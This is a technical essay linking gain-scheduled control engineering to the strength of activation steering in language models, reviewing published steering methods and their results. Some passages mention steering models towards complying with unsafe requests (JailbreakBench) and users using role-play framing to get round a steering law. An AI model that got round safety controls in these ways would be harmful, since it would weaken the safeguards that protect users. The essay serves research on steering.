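# Making language-model steering stable across contexts: lessons from gain-scheduled control

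## What gain scheduling is and what steering a language model is

Gain scheduling is a way to control a machine whose response changes with its operating conditions. Engineers design a simple controller for each of several conditions, and a measured signal such as airspeed determines which controller to use or how to blend them. Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text. The basic method adds the vector with the same strength in every context. Recent methods vary the strength with context, which gives them the structure of a gain-scheduled controller, and engineers have decades of experience with how such controllers fail.

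### Feedback, gain and stability

Adjusting a shower illustrates the basic terms of control engineering. Someone who wants water at 38 °C feels that it is too cold, turns the tap towards hot, waits for the water to settle and corrects again. This is feedback, because a measurement of the result determines the next action. The tap, pipes and boiler are the plant, the engineers' word for the system they are controlling. The setpoint is the wanted temperature, and the error is the gap between the setpoint and the measured temperature. The gain is how far the person turns the tap for each degree of error.

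Suppose one notch of the tap changes the temperature by b degrees, and the person turns it k notches per degree of error. One correction then changes an error e into

e′ = (1 − bk) e.

With b = 1 and k = 0.5, each correction halves the error. The loop is stable, meaning that errors die away. If b is 5 and k stays the same, the multiplier becomes −1.5, so each correction overshoots by more than the error it started from, and the water swings further and further between hot and cold. With b = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.95, and the loop is stable but so slow that 60% of the error remains after ten corrections. The loop is stable only when bk is between 0 and 2.

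In a real tap, b varies. A notch has little effect near the ends of the range and a large effect in the middle, and the effect also depends on the water pressure. One value of b therefore describes the tap only near one position and one pressure, which together are called an operating point. Replacing the tap's true curve with its slope at that point is called linearisation. The linear model makes the arithmetic above possible, but it becomes inaccurate when the pressure changes, for example when someone opens another tap in the house.

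### Why one linear controller fails over a wide range

An aircraft has the same problem. Pilots and autopilots raise or lower the nose with the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail. The force on an elevator grows with the density of the air and the square of the speed, so doubling the speed at a given height roughly quadruples b. If a designer picks k so that bk is 0.6 in slow flight, bk is 2.4 at twice the speed, and the loop diverges. If the designer instead picks k so that bk is 0.6 at the higher speed, bk is 0.15 in slow flight, and each correction removes only 15% of the error. Real pitch dynamics have several interacting variables, but the remedy is still to lower k as b rises.

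*Gain Scheduling*, a set of Lund University lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives practical examples. The flight example marks four operating conditions on a chart of altitude against Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), and the pitch controller's gains depend on airspeed, altitude and Mach number. A simpler example is a valve whose flow rises much faster at the open end of its range than at the closed end. With a single controller, the control loop is either too slow or unstable. Passing the control signal through a crude inverse of the valve's curve lets the same controller work at low, middle and high settings. The Cranfield University thesis *Gain scheduling for a passenger aircraft control system to satisfy handling qualities* (2010) reports that a scheduled controller performed considerably better than a fixed one for a Boeing 747.

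Gain scheduling has its roots in flight control. *Research on gain scheduling* (2000) takes its early examples from flight control and car engines, and Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* dates much of the classical theory to the 1960s.

### The classical procedure

Leith and Leithead set out the standard design method in five steps.

1. The engineer chooses a quantity ρ, the scheduling variable, that labels the plant's equilibrium points. These are conditions in which the plant stays put if nothing disturbs it, such as level flight at a given speed and height.
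2. At one such point, ρ₀, the engineer linearises the plant. If its equations are ẋ = F(x, r), with x the state and r the input, the local model is δẋ = (∂F/∂x) δx + (∂F/∂r) δr, where δ marks a small departure from equilibrium and both derivatives take their values at ρ₀.
3. The engineer designs a linear controller for that local model, treating ρ₀ as a constant.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 at other points gives a family of controllers, and interpolation fills the gaps between them.
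5. To implement the result, the engineer puts the measured, moving ρ in place of the constant ρ₀.

Gain scheduling is appealing largely because step 3 can use well-tested linear methods, which safety certification often expects, as Leith and Leithead point out. Step 4 is more ad hoc, as designers usually interpolate the controllers' coefficients linearly and add design points until the behaviour between them is satisfactory. In their work on wind turbines, Leith and Leithead found that a poor choice of implementation in step 5 could cancel the entire benefit of scheduling.

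Step 5 also relies on an assumption from step 3, that ρ is constant. The designer checks each controller at a fixed ρ (frozen-parameter analysis), but ρ changes in use, and a fast change can destabilise a loop that passes the check at every fixed value. The journal article *Gain Scheduling* (1992) therefore gives the rule of thumb "schedule on a slow variable".

### How a language model produces a token

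A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. In the account that *Selective Steering* (2026) gives, token i enters layer ℓ as a vector h, and the layer makes two additions to it:

h_mid = h + Attention(h and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

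with a normalisation before each block. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Since both blocks add to the vector instead of overwriting it, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, and that token becomes the next input.

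In attention, every layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Old keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how a prefill pass fills this key-value cache from the prompt and each later step appends the new token's key and value at every layer. If steering changes a token's keys and values, those changes therefore stay in the cache for the rest of the text.

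### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that goes with some behaviour. The usual recipe is the difference in means. One collects texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, records the activations h at a chosen layer, and subtracts the averages:

s = mean of h over texts with the behaviour − mean of h over texts without it.

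During generation the software replaces h with

h* = h + c s,

where the number c is the steering strength. A negative c pushes away from the behaviour.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) builds one such vector from 297 correct solutions by a small reasoning model, to compare with another method. In each solution, Vitenko reads the activation at two paragraph breaks of similar depth, one just before a paragraph that opens with "Wait" and one just before an ordinary step. Subtracting the average "Wait" activation from the average ordinary-step activation gives a direction that points from doubting towards carrying on.

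Steering is older than today's chat models. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes work from 2019 that found vectors that made a frozen recurrent network reproduce a chosen sentence. A 2022 follow-up on transformers coined the term "steering vector", at first for a vector that yields one exact sentence, and introduced the difference of means for steering towards a quality such as positive sentiment. In one example from that work, steering "the desserts were very bland" towards positive sentiment has no effect at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, changes "bland" to "tasty" at 1.5, and changes nothing further at 2.0. Strong steering in the opposite direction makes a sentence of praise end in the repetition "taste is bitter taste is bitter". Two sentences prove little in general, but the pattern of no visible effect, then a flip, then damaged text is far from linear.

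Steering strengths from different papers cannot be compared directly because the papers define them differently. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) defines c as a multiplier on the raw difference. Vitenko scales the vector to the length of the current activation, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines strength as a fraction of each token's norm.

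A steering law is the rule that turns current activations into an edit. The simplest law adds c s at every token. An engineer would call it open-loop, because the size of the push does not depend on how strongly the text already shows the behaviour. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes directional ablation, which subtracts from h its projection on the steering vector. This edit removes more when the activation contains more of the behaviour's direction, which amounts to feedback with a setpoint of zero. A steering law may also contain a gate, which sets when, or how much, to steer.

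### The layer loop and the token loop

An edit to the residual stream affects later computation by two routes, which Belitsky and colleagues call vertical (through the remaining layers of the same forward pass) and horizontal (into the tokens that come after). Along either route, the effect of one edit can reach the point where the next edit is made, so each route forms a loop. Control methods for steering differ in which loop they close, and a guarantee about one loop gives little assurance about the other.

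In the layer loop, the layer number plays the part of time. If z is the activation entering layer k, φ the layer's computation and u the edit, then

z(k+1) = φ(z(k)) + u(k),

which is the form that Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use. Their method, A-LQR, measures the projection at every layer as the model runs and sizes the edit by the remaining error, so it closes this loop. PID Steering, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, also treats layers as time steps, but it computes its corrections beforehand from average activations over a dataset, and Skifstad and colleagues therefore class it as effectively open-loop.

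An edit at one layer acts through the token loop in two ways. It changes the keys and values that all higher layers compute for the current token, which go into the cache, and it may also change which token the sampling rule picks. The second effect is abrupt because a small edit often leaves the choice unchanged, but when it does change the token, all the later text continues from that different token.

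A simplified calculation shows why the token loop matters even when the steering strength is fixed. Suppose each token's displacement along the steering vector is a times the previous token's, plus a constant c added by the steering law. If a is below 1, the displacement settles at c / (1 − a), which is twice c when a = 0.5 and ten times c when a = 0.9. If a is 1 or more, the displacement grows without limit. A transformer probably doesn't have a single constant a, but the calculation explains how a strength that looks right on short answers can be too large on long ones.

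The evidence suggests that the size of this effect depends on what share of tokens one steers. Xenos and colleagues kept the cache across 20-turn conversations, and under plain difference-of-means steering the share of replies that were both on-concept and fluent fell from 36% to 10%. Their own vector, which filters out variation shared with other concepts, sustained a score of 80%, so the quality of the direction matters as well as the strength. The fall could have come from the edited cache or from the model's own earlier replies, since both were present in these conversations. Vitenko steered only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of tokens, and found little effect on the tokens that followed.

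Belitsky and colleagues replace repeated edits with a single one. After prefill, they change the cached keys and values of one prompt token, then let generation run. They argue that this keeps the effects of steering from compounding, as they do in ordinary steering, because cached vectors do not pass through the layers again. On a science question set (ARC-Challenge), the method raised Llama-3.2-3B from 74.3% to 79.3% correct, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2%. On grade-school mathematics, the same model fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. The compounding argument is plausible, but accuracy scores do not test it directly.

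A-LQR falls between these cases. Its design does not account for token-by-token generation, and it applies the same gains at each new token. It measures the current activation each time, so it responds to whatever earlier edits have left in the cache, but the design leaves out the current edit's effect on later tokens.

### How far the correspondence goes

| Control term | In an aircraft | In a steered language model |
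|---|---|---|
| Plant | Airframe and engines | The model producing text |
| State | Speed, pitch angle, pitch rate | Residual-stream vectors, cached keys and values |
| Control input | Elevator angle | The edit to the residual stream |
| Gain | Elevator movement per degree of error | Steering strength |
| Setpoint | Commanded pitch | Target projection on the steering vector |
| Operating point | Level flight at one speed and height | A type of context, such as a medical question or a role-play |
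| Scheduling variable | Airspeed, height | A signal computed from the prompt or the activations |
| Time step | Tick of the controller's clock | Next layer, or next token |
| Disturbance | Gust | Wording of the prompt, randomness in sampling |

The row for gain needs a qualification. Nguyen and colleagues interpret ordinary steering as a proportional controller, whose output is a gain times the error, and treat the difference in means as the error. But that difference is an average over a dataset, so it is the same whether the current text is far from the target or already past it. In the shower example, this would be like turning the tap by the amount the average bather needs.

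A larger gap is that a robot controller can often measure the quantity it regulates, whereas toxicity and honesty can't be measured as directly. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers a robot's neural network using the error at each time step, which is the target value minus the current value. When the quantity is height, for instance, the target is twice the initial height. Skifstad and colleagues score toxicity with a trained classifier and truthfulness with judge models, after the text has been generated. During steering, their controller measures only the projection on the steering vector. They note that the relation between the projection's target value and how often a concept appears in the text varies from concept to concept.

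The projection can also measure something other than the intended concept. Xenos and colleagues built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic, then computed the steering vector as the concept's mean minus the mean of all classes. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score dropped from 0.565 to 0.306. A controller using that vector as its sensor could hold the projection exactly at the setpoint while regulating mostly the topic.

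Text generation also has no equilibrium, because each token changes the context for the next. The classical procedure takes all its linear models from equilibria, such as an aircraft in steady level flight. Engineers can instead linearise around a moving trajectory, as Skifstad and colleagues do along the average path of activations through the layers. Leith and Leithead warn that a controller designed this way is valid only near its own trajectory, and they found no results on combining several such controllers to cover a wider range. Steering laws for different contexts would have to be combined in this way. Leith and Leithead's survey does describe a form of linearisation that holds far from equilibrium, but it starts from explicit differential equations, which nobody has for a conversation.

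Stability means something different in the layer loop. Classical stability concerns behaviour over the long run, but a forward pass ends after a few dozen layers. Suppose each of 30 layers adds one unit of displacement. If each layer passes on the previous total unchanged, the final displacement is 30 units. If each layer also amplifies the total it receives by 10%, the final displacement is about 164 units. Both are finite, so neither counts as a runaway, but the second could easily wreck the text. A designer therefore needs a bound on the error at the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues used a randomly initialised 150-layer network alongside a pretrained model to make a lasting error visible. The token loop has no comparable natural end, so the classical question about long-run behaviour applies fully there.

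Finally, people can write prompts to get around a steering law, whereas the weather does not respond to an autopilot's gains. Someone who wants to avoid the steering that applies to medical questions can put the question inside a role-play, so that the scheduling variable indicates fiction while the request stays medical. Control engineers do design for worst-case disturbances, but they start with a limit on how large the disturbance can be, and it is hard to say what that limit would be for arbitrary text. Failure rates also mean something different for steering, because a prompt that defeats the steering law can be copied and used again, while a combination of gusts that defeats an autopilot once in a million flights may never recur.

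## Finding out whether one fixed steering strength is enough

A designer should first check whether a single strength works in every context, because a schedule adds new ways to fail. The signal that selects the strength can be wrong about the context, users can manipulate that signal, and a blend of two tested strengths may itself be untested.

The shower arithmetic shows that a plant can vary a good deal before it needs a schedule, though how much depends on how much of the error each correction must remove. If each correction must remove at least 20%, bk has to lie between 0.2 and 1.8, and one value of k works everywhere as long as the largest b is at most nine times the smallest. An aircraft whose b quadruples meets this condition, since a k that gives bk = 0.4 in slow flight gives 1.6 in fast flight, and both remove 40% of the error. If each correction must remove at least 50%, bk has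 to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The largest b can then be at most three times the smallest, so the same aircraft needs a schedule.

The edit can also vary when the gain is fixed. A-LQR, the feedback method from the previous section, uses one set of gains for all contexts but sizes each edit according to the measured error.

### Comparing the acceptable ranges

The test for a steering law resembles a dose-response study in medicine. In each context, the designer steers a set of prompts at a series of strengths, starting from zero, and scores both the behaviour and the quality of the text. The acceptable range runs from the lowest strength that produces enough of the behaviour to the highest at which the text is still good enough. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range in each context, and the ranges have no gaps, one strength serves every context when

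largest L ≤ smallest U.

In an invented example, a company wants its assistant to admit uncertainty more openly. It tests two models in three contexts and requires scores out of 100 of at least 70 for behaviour and 75 for coherence.

| Context | Acceptable strengths, model A | Acceptable strengths, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Coding help | 1.5 to 4.0 | 1.5 to 4.0 |
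| Role-play | 2.0 to 5.0 | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| All three | 2.0 to 3.0 | none |

Model A doesn't need a schedule, because a strength of 2.5 works throughout. For model B, a strength of 3.0 is too weak for role-play, and 3.5 damages the medical answers. Two strengths are enough for model B, such as 2.0 for medical questions and 3.75 for role-play. Coding help works at both strengths, so it does no harm if the gate mistakes coding for role-play, but mistaking a medical question for role-play damages the answer.

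Finding the ends of a range can take little compute. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use bisection to find the strength that gives a chosen coherence. They start with the interval from 0 to 10, test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the target and repeat until the interval is narrower than 0.01. Bisection works here only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises.

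The lower end needs a control condition, since any large enough push changes the text somehow. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), plots its steering results against a band produced by random vectors. On a Gemma model, the steered curve was outside that band by a strength of 1000 and furthest from it at 2000.

Opposite steering directions need separate curves. In *Model vs. User* (2026), steering Llama-8B at strength 4 towards one of two competing values, self-direction and security, left coherence at 91.0, while steering towards the other cut it to 28.5.

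Late turns of a conversation are worth treating as a separate context. In their 20-turn test, Xenos and colleagues tuned the settings on the first turn alone, and plain steering ended in repetition loops. They did not sweep the strength again at turn 20, so it is unclear whether weaker steering would have worked there.

### What measured curves look like

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as personality traits, deception and the use of capital letters. They swept the strength from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Expression of the behaviour rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance to the question fell as strength increased. The text may therefore already be too poor to accept at the strength where the behaviour is expressed most. Averaged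 over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers.

The curves also differed by type of behaviour. Personas and formatting peaked highest, at modest steering strengths, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. A designer can't predict these differences from the vectors, since the distance between the activations for positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045).

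Some behaviours have no acceptable range of steering strengths. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three ways that five traits responded to increasing strength. Autonomy and deference had a usable range that ended abruptly. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths and then jumped to a new, stable pattern at high ones, which would make a bisection search fail. For persistence and risk calibration, more strength only suppressed the model's usual action without replacing it. A schedule can't help with those two, because there is no good strength to choose.

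Scheduling is needed only if the acceptable range of strengths for a single behaviour moves from context to context. If the range differs only between behaviours, a designer can tune one fixed strength for each. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements on this in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts each, using two kinds of steering vector at up to 45 strengths, which gave 1.4 million texts. A judge model labelled each text as under-steered, successful or over-steered. The range of successful strengths differed strongly between concepts in both position and width. It also moved between prompts, but less.

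This is weaker support for scheduling than the headline variation suggests. But the prompts were ordinary instructions, and long conversations or role-play might move the window further. Fan and colleagues also trained a predictor that uses activations from the first few generated tokens to rank the strengths for each prompt. Trying up to 20 of the top-ranked strengths recovered about 98% of the successes found by exhaustive search, with about 11% of the generated tokens. This did much better than using one strength per concept carried over from training prompts. Some of that advantage comes from allowing up to 20 attempts, whereas a deployed steering law is usually limited to one.

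A steering strength tuned in one context may fail in another, even for the same behaviour. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned 36 style vectors on short questions such as how to improve at public speaking. For each vector they tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, chose the setting that gave the strongest style with a coherence score of at least 75, and then refined the strength in steps of 0.1. They applied these settings unchanged to writing summaries and emails. Second-person narration and section headers largely failed to carry over, while tweet style became much stronger. The scoring method also changed between tasks, which may explain part of the difference. They did not sweep the strength again on the new tasks, so it remains unknown whether a different strength would have worked for both.

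The ranges of strengths that work on different tasks can overlap. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested strengths from 0 to 0.5 on Llama-3.2-1B, using common-sense questions and grade-school mathematics. On both, accuracy changed smoothly with strength, and a broad range of strengths beat no steering. Someone with curves like these has no reason to build a schedule. However, the evidence covers only two tasks on one small model, and the method already uses the model's uncertainty to guide its edits.

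### Why the best strength depends on the context

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of strength in a simplified model, which turns each context into one vector and uses a fixed matrix to turn that vector into a score for every possible next token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides the exponentials by their sum to get probabilities. The analysis assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly and that the steering vector is a difference in means.

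Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after texts that show the concept, minus the average after texts that do not. If p(z) is the token's probability without steering, its probability at strength c works out as

p_c(z) = p(z) exp(c M(z)) / (sum of p(y) exp(c M(y)) over all tokens y).

As steering strength increases, a token's probability rises while its M is above the probability-weighted average of M. Steering also raises that average, which eventually exceeds the M of almost every token, so most tokens rise to a peak in probability and then fall. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and at large strengths they have nearly all the probability. Tokens that belong to the concept peak later than the others, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is favoured but the probability is not yet concentrated on those few tokens.

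The strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the probabilities before steering, which vary with the context. Suppose M is −1 for "dull", 1 for "pleasant" and 2 for "ecstatic". If their probabilities without steering are 90%, 8% and 2%, "pleasant" peaks at a strength of 1.5. If they are 50%, 40% and 10%, it peaks at 0.77. Using 0.77 in the first context leaves "dull" at 61%, while using 1.5 in the second makes "ecstatic" the most likely word, at 51%.

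The analysis also covers the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small strengths,

increase in loss ≈ ½ V c²,

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model might produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term in c alone, so steering in either direction makes the model a worse predictor of general text. Halving a small strength cuts the cost to a quarter. The same formula shows that a schedule is not automatically gentler. If V is the same everywhere, steering at 2c in half the contexts and not at all in the rest costs twice as much on average as steering at c throughout.

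In a real transformer, the quadratic rule holds only when the steering strength is near zero. At very large strengths, the final normalisation leaves only the direction of the steering vector, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and the loss levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the rise and fall in token probabilities across models and concepts. The loss was U-shaped near zero and flat further out. As strength increased, how often a concept appeared in the text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation dominated the text.

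An S-curve seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's inverted U. The concept's total probability probably keeps rising while the text shrinks to a few repeated words, which a judge would no longer score as a convincing imitation of a pirate.

The theory makes the narrow assumptions that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that each context contains only one concept. It covers only one next token, so it leaves out the token loop. It gives a reason to expect the best strength to vary with context, but a designer can't use it to predict how much.

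### CLAS, a strength that the model's activations set

Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), which Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, introduced, is the most direct comparison so far between a fixed and a varying strength. It keeps the steering direction s fixed, with length 1, and replaces the constant strength with a linear function of the activation:

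h* = h + (w · h + b) s.

The sensing vector w and the number b are learned separately for each layer. If w is zero, the formula reduces to a fixed strength per layer. In control terms, the activation is the scheduling variable. CLAS edits every token at every layer, and each edit changes the activations measured at later layers, so CLAS closes the layer loop.

To obtain s, the researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell activations with the concept from activations without it. They then froze the language model and adjusted w and b so that the model assigned high probability to ten example answers. For the fixed-strength baseline, they used the same directions, tried 20 strengths and applied the single best-scoring one to all layers.

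The comparison covered 11 tasks and four models. It included DSAS, another adaptive method, which scales a preset edit by a classifier's estimate of whether the token needs steering. The accuracies below are averages, in percent, for directions from a recursive feature machine, a classifier that learns which directions in the activations matter most.

| Model | CLAS | DSAS | Fixed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
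| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.9 | 49.0 | 51.3 |

CLAS also had the highest average with the other two kinds of direction, but sometimes by a small margin. With the difference-in-means direction on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 77.5, compared with 75.9 for a fixed strength.

The gains were very uneven across tasks. These are averages over the four models:

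| Task | Behaviour to produce | CLAS | Fixed strength | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Answer once when told to repeat | 93.75 | 58.50 | +35.25 |
| GSM8K | Reason step by step in mathematics | 76.00 | 42.00 | +34.00 |
| MNMT | Translate into Chinese and French | 65.00 | 43.25 | +21.75 |
| MMLU | Answer correctly when told not to | 79.50 | 58.50 | +21.00 |
| JailbreakBench | Comply with unsafe requests | 80.25 | 62.00 | +18.25 |
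| TLDR | Write a first-person summary | 64.75 | 55.75 | +9.00 |
| LeetCode | Program in C++ | 62.50 | 57.00 | +5.50 |
| Alpaca | Follow plain instructions | 90.75 | 87.75 | +3.00 |
| IMDb | Turn a negative review positive | 87.50 | 86.00 | +1.50 |
| ToxicChat | Refuse toxic requests | 94.50 | 95.00 | −0.50 |
| Grandiloquent | Use overcomplicated words | 77.00 | 81.75 | −4.75 |

Each task had only 50 test prompts per model. At an accuracy near 80%, chance can move the difference between two methods by about 16 points on one model, or 8 points averaged over four, assuming independent samples. The differences in the bottom five rows could therefore be due to chance. The large gains and the overall averages are well outside that margin, but averaging hides cases where a fixed strength did better. On the smallest model, for example, CLAS got 8% of translations right, while a fixed strength got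 21%.

It is less clear that the large gains come from matching the strength to the context. The fixed-strength baseline already had its own strength for every task and model, so the improvement must come from varying the strength within a task, between prompts, tokens or layers. Differences between layers alone don't seem to explain it. When Hsu and colleagues learned a separate fixed strength for each layer from the same example answers, the average on Llama-3.1-8B was 54.0, below the 73.8 from simple search.

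A bigger doubt comes from an experiment in which Hsu and colleagues replaced s with a random vector and trained w and b as before. On Qwen2.5-7B this scored 72.4, compared with 65.1 for a proper steering direction at a fixed strength. Random directions did about as well as the proper ones on six tasks, including the four with the largest gains. On translation, CLAS improved on the unsteered models by 55.75 points with a random direction and by 47.25 with the proper one. For these tasks, the learned sensing vectors seem to work mainly as a small amount of extra training, so there is no reason to expect the same gains from a hand-designed schedule that only changes the strength between, say, medical questions and role-play.

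An experiment on structured output provides a cleaner case for varying the strength. The model had to return three versions of a document in separate fields, the first rewritten negatively, the second rewritten positively and the third copied exactly. The first field needs a negative strength and the second a positive one, so the acceptable ranges cannot overlap. None of the 40 fixed strengths that Hsu and colleagues tried did well on both fields. CLAS did well on both in all four models and copied the third field almost perfectly. The same held for two other pairs of opposites, simple against complex vocabulary and wordy text against summaries.

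CLAS can also do more damage outside its target task. Hsu and colleagues measured this by steering towards one task and testing on all 11, this time with prompts that stated each task explicitly. The numbers are average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the unsteered model.

| Target task | Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
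| GSM8K | CLAS | −1.73 | +1.27 | −6.55 | −5.55 |
| GSM8K | Fixed | −2.73 | −1.64 | −13.45 | −14.27 |
| ToxicChat | CLAS | −3.55 | −11.82 | −7.82 | −30.45 |
| ToxicChat | Fixed | +0.09 | −1.55 | −12.18 | −8.00 |
| JailbreakBench | CLAS | −1.18 | −1.91 | −18.73 | −13.09 |
| JailbreakBench | Fixed | −4.45 | −9.64 | +1.09 | +3.45 |

These averages include the target task, whose improvement hides some of the harm. When Hsu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B towards refusing toxic requests, its score on multiple-choice questions fell by 88 points with CLAS and by 6 with a fixed strength. CLAS learned its strengths from ten examples of the target task, so it was not trained to keep them near zero on unrelated prompts. A designer who moves from a fixed to a learned strength should therefore also run the dose-response test on contexts that need no steering.

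Adapting the steering strength is not enough by itself. Across the three kinds of direction and four models, DSAS scored between 4.7 points below a fixed strength and 2.6 points above it. Hsu and colleagues suggest two reasons. DSAS multiplies all its gates by one global strength, which can't adjust to differences in activation size between layers, and its classifier learns when to steer rather than how much steering works best. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced DSAS, reports that adding it to difference-of-means steering cut toxic output from 14.2% to 9.8% on Qwen 2.5 (7B), within the same limits on damage to other abilities.

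The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. In the comparison by Hsu and colleagues, the steering was meant to change the model's response to nearly every prompt, so a gate that withholds steering could help little. The toxicity tests also measured damage on ordinary text, and withholding steering there provides most of a gate's benefit.

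## Choosing the signal that sets the steering strength

If no single strength works in every context, the steering law needs a signal that distinguishes the contexts. Control engineers' rules of thumb are that a scheduling variable should capture the plant's nonlinearity and vary slowly. Shamma and Athans (1988), in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, turned both rules into mathematical conditions. In language models the rules tend to conflict, because steering changes the signals that best show what the model is currently writing.

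### Why the signal should capture the nonlinearity and vary slowly

The controller uses one linear model of the plant at each value of the scheduling variable. If the plant's response also depends on something else, that model will sometimes be wrong, and no choice of gains can fix this. Speed alone is not enough for an aircraft, because its response also depends on air density. Air at 10 km has about a third of its sea-level density, so a gain that suits a certain speed near the ground gives only about a third of the intended correction at the same speed at that height. Dynamic pressure, which is half the density times the square of the speed, accounts for both. Bernhardsson and Åström list it among their examples of scheduling variables.

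Leith and Leithead make the rule precise by writing the plant as

ẋ = Ax + Br + f(ρ),

where A and B are constant matrices and f contains all the nonlinearity. The right scheduling variable is then ρ. One can always satisfy this definition by letting ρ contain the entire state and input, but a schedule is practical only if ρ is a few numbers. Engineers usually find those numbers through physical insight, as Leith and Leithead note.

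A designer can test a candidate for ρ against the acceptable ranges from the dose-response test, since nobody has equations for a language model from which to derive ρ. The designer sorts the test prompts by the signal's value, divides them into bands and compares the ranges within each band. If no single strength works for all the prompts in a band, the signal is grouping contexts that need different treatment. In the invented model B, for example, no single strength suits both medical questions and role-play. A toxicity detector would probably give low readings for both, so it would be useless for this schedule even if it detected toxicity perfectly.

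The second rule exists because frozen-parameter analysis ignores changes in the variable. Bernhardsson and Åström give an example in which the plant's resonance frequency depends on a parameter θ. For every constant θ between −1 and 1, the controlled plant responds to a step in the same smooth way, but when θ follows cos(2t), the loop becomes unstable. The plant's natural frequency is about 1, so θ varies at about twice that frequency and feeds energy into the oscillation, much as a child makes a swing go higher by shifting weight twice per cycle.

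How slowly the signal should change depends on how quickly the loop can correct errors. MathWorks, which makes control-design software, recommends external parameters that vary slowly compared with the control bandwidth, which is roughly the speed of that correction. If a deviation in a model's text fades by 20% per token, a signal that drifts over several hundred tokens is slow enough, but one that jumps with every word is too fast.

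### External and internal signals

Airspeed is nearly an external signal. The elevators affect it, since an aircraft loses speed as it climbs, but they change the pitch much sooner. Angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the craft, is an internal signal because the controls change it directly. Shamma and Cloutier (1993), in *Gain-Scheduled Missile Autopilot Design Using Linear Parameter Varying Transformations*, still used it for scheduling because they could write the missile's dynamics as a linear system that depends on this angle.

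Such conflicts between the two rules are common. Alleyne and Rasmussen point out in *Stable Gain-Scheduling on Endogenous Signals* (2005) that the variables that best capture a plant's nonlinearity are often functions of its own outputs or control inputs. The designer may then have no limit on how fast the variable can change. Proving stability for arbitrarily fast changes is not enough, because a large disturbance can push an internal variable outside the range for which the designer has models.

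A label computed from the user's message before the reply begins is an external signal, since steering can't change it during that reply. The label also stays fixed as the text changes, so it misses the shift when a medical answer drifts into a story. A signal computed from the current activations can follow that drift, but it is internal, so steering changes it too. A strong edit may push its values outside the data used to build it.

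### Four ways to measure the context

Published methods differ in how often they measure the context and how much of the edit each measurement controls. In the formulas here, α is the steering strength, d is the steering vector, and c is the direction along which the method measures the signal.

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, is an early method of this kind. It adds a refusal vector only when the activation at a chosen layer passes a test:

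h* = h + α d if |c · h| / (|c| |h|) > θ, and h* = h otherwise.

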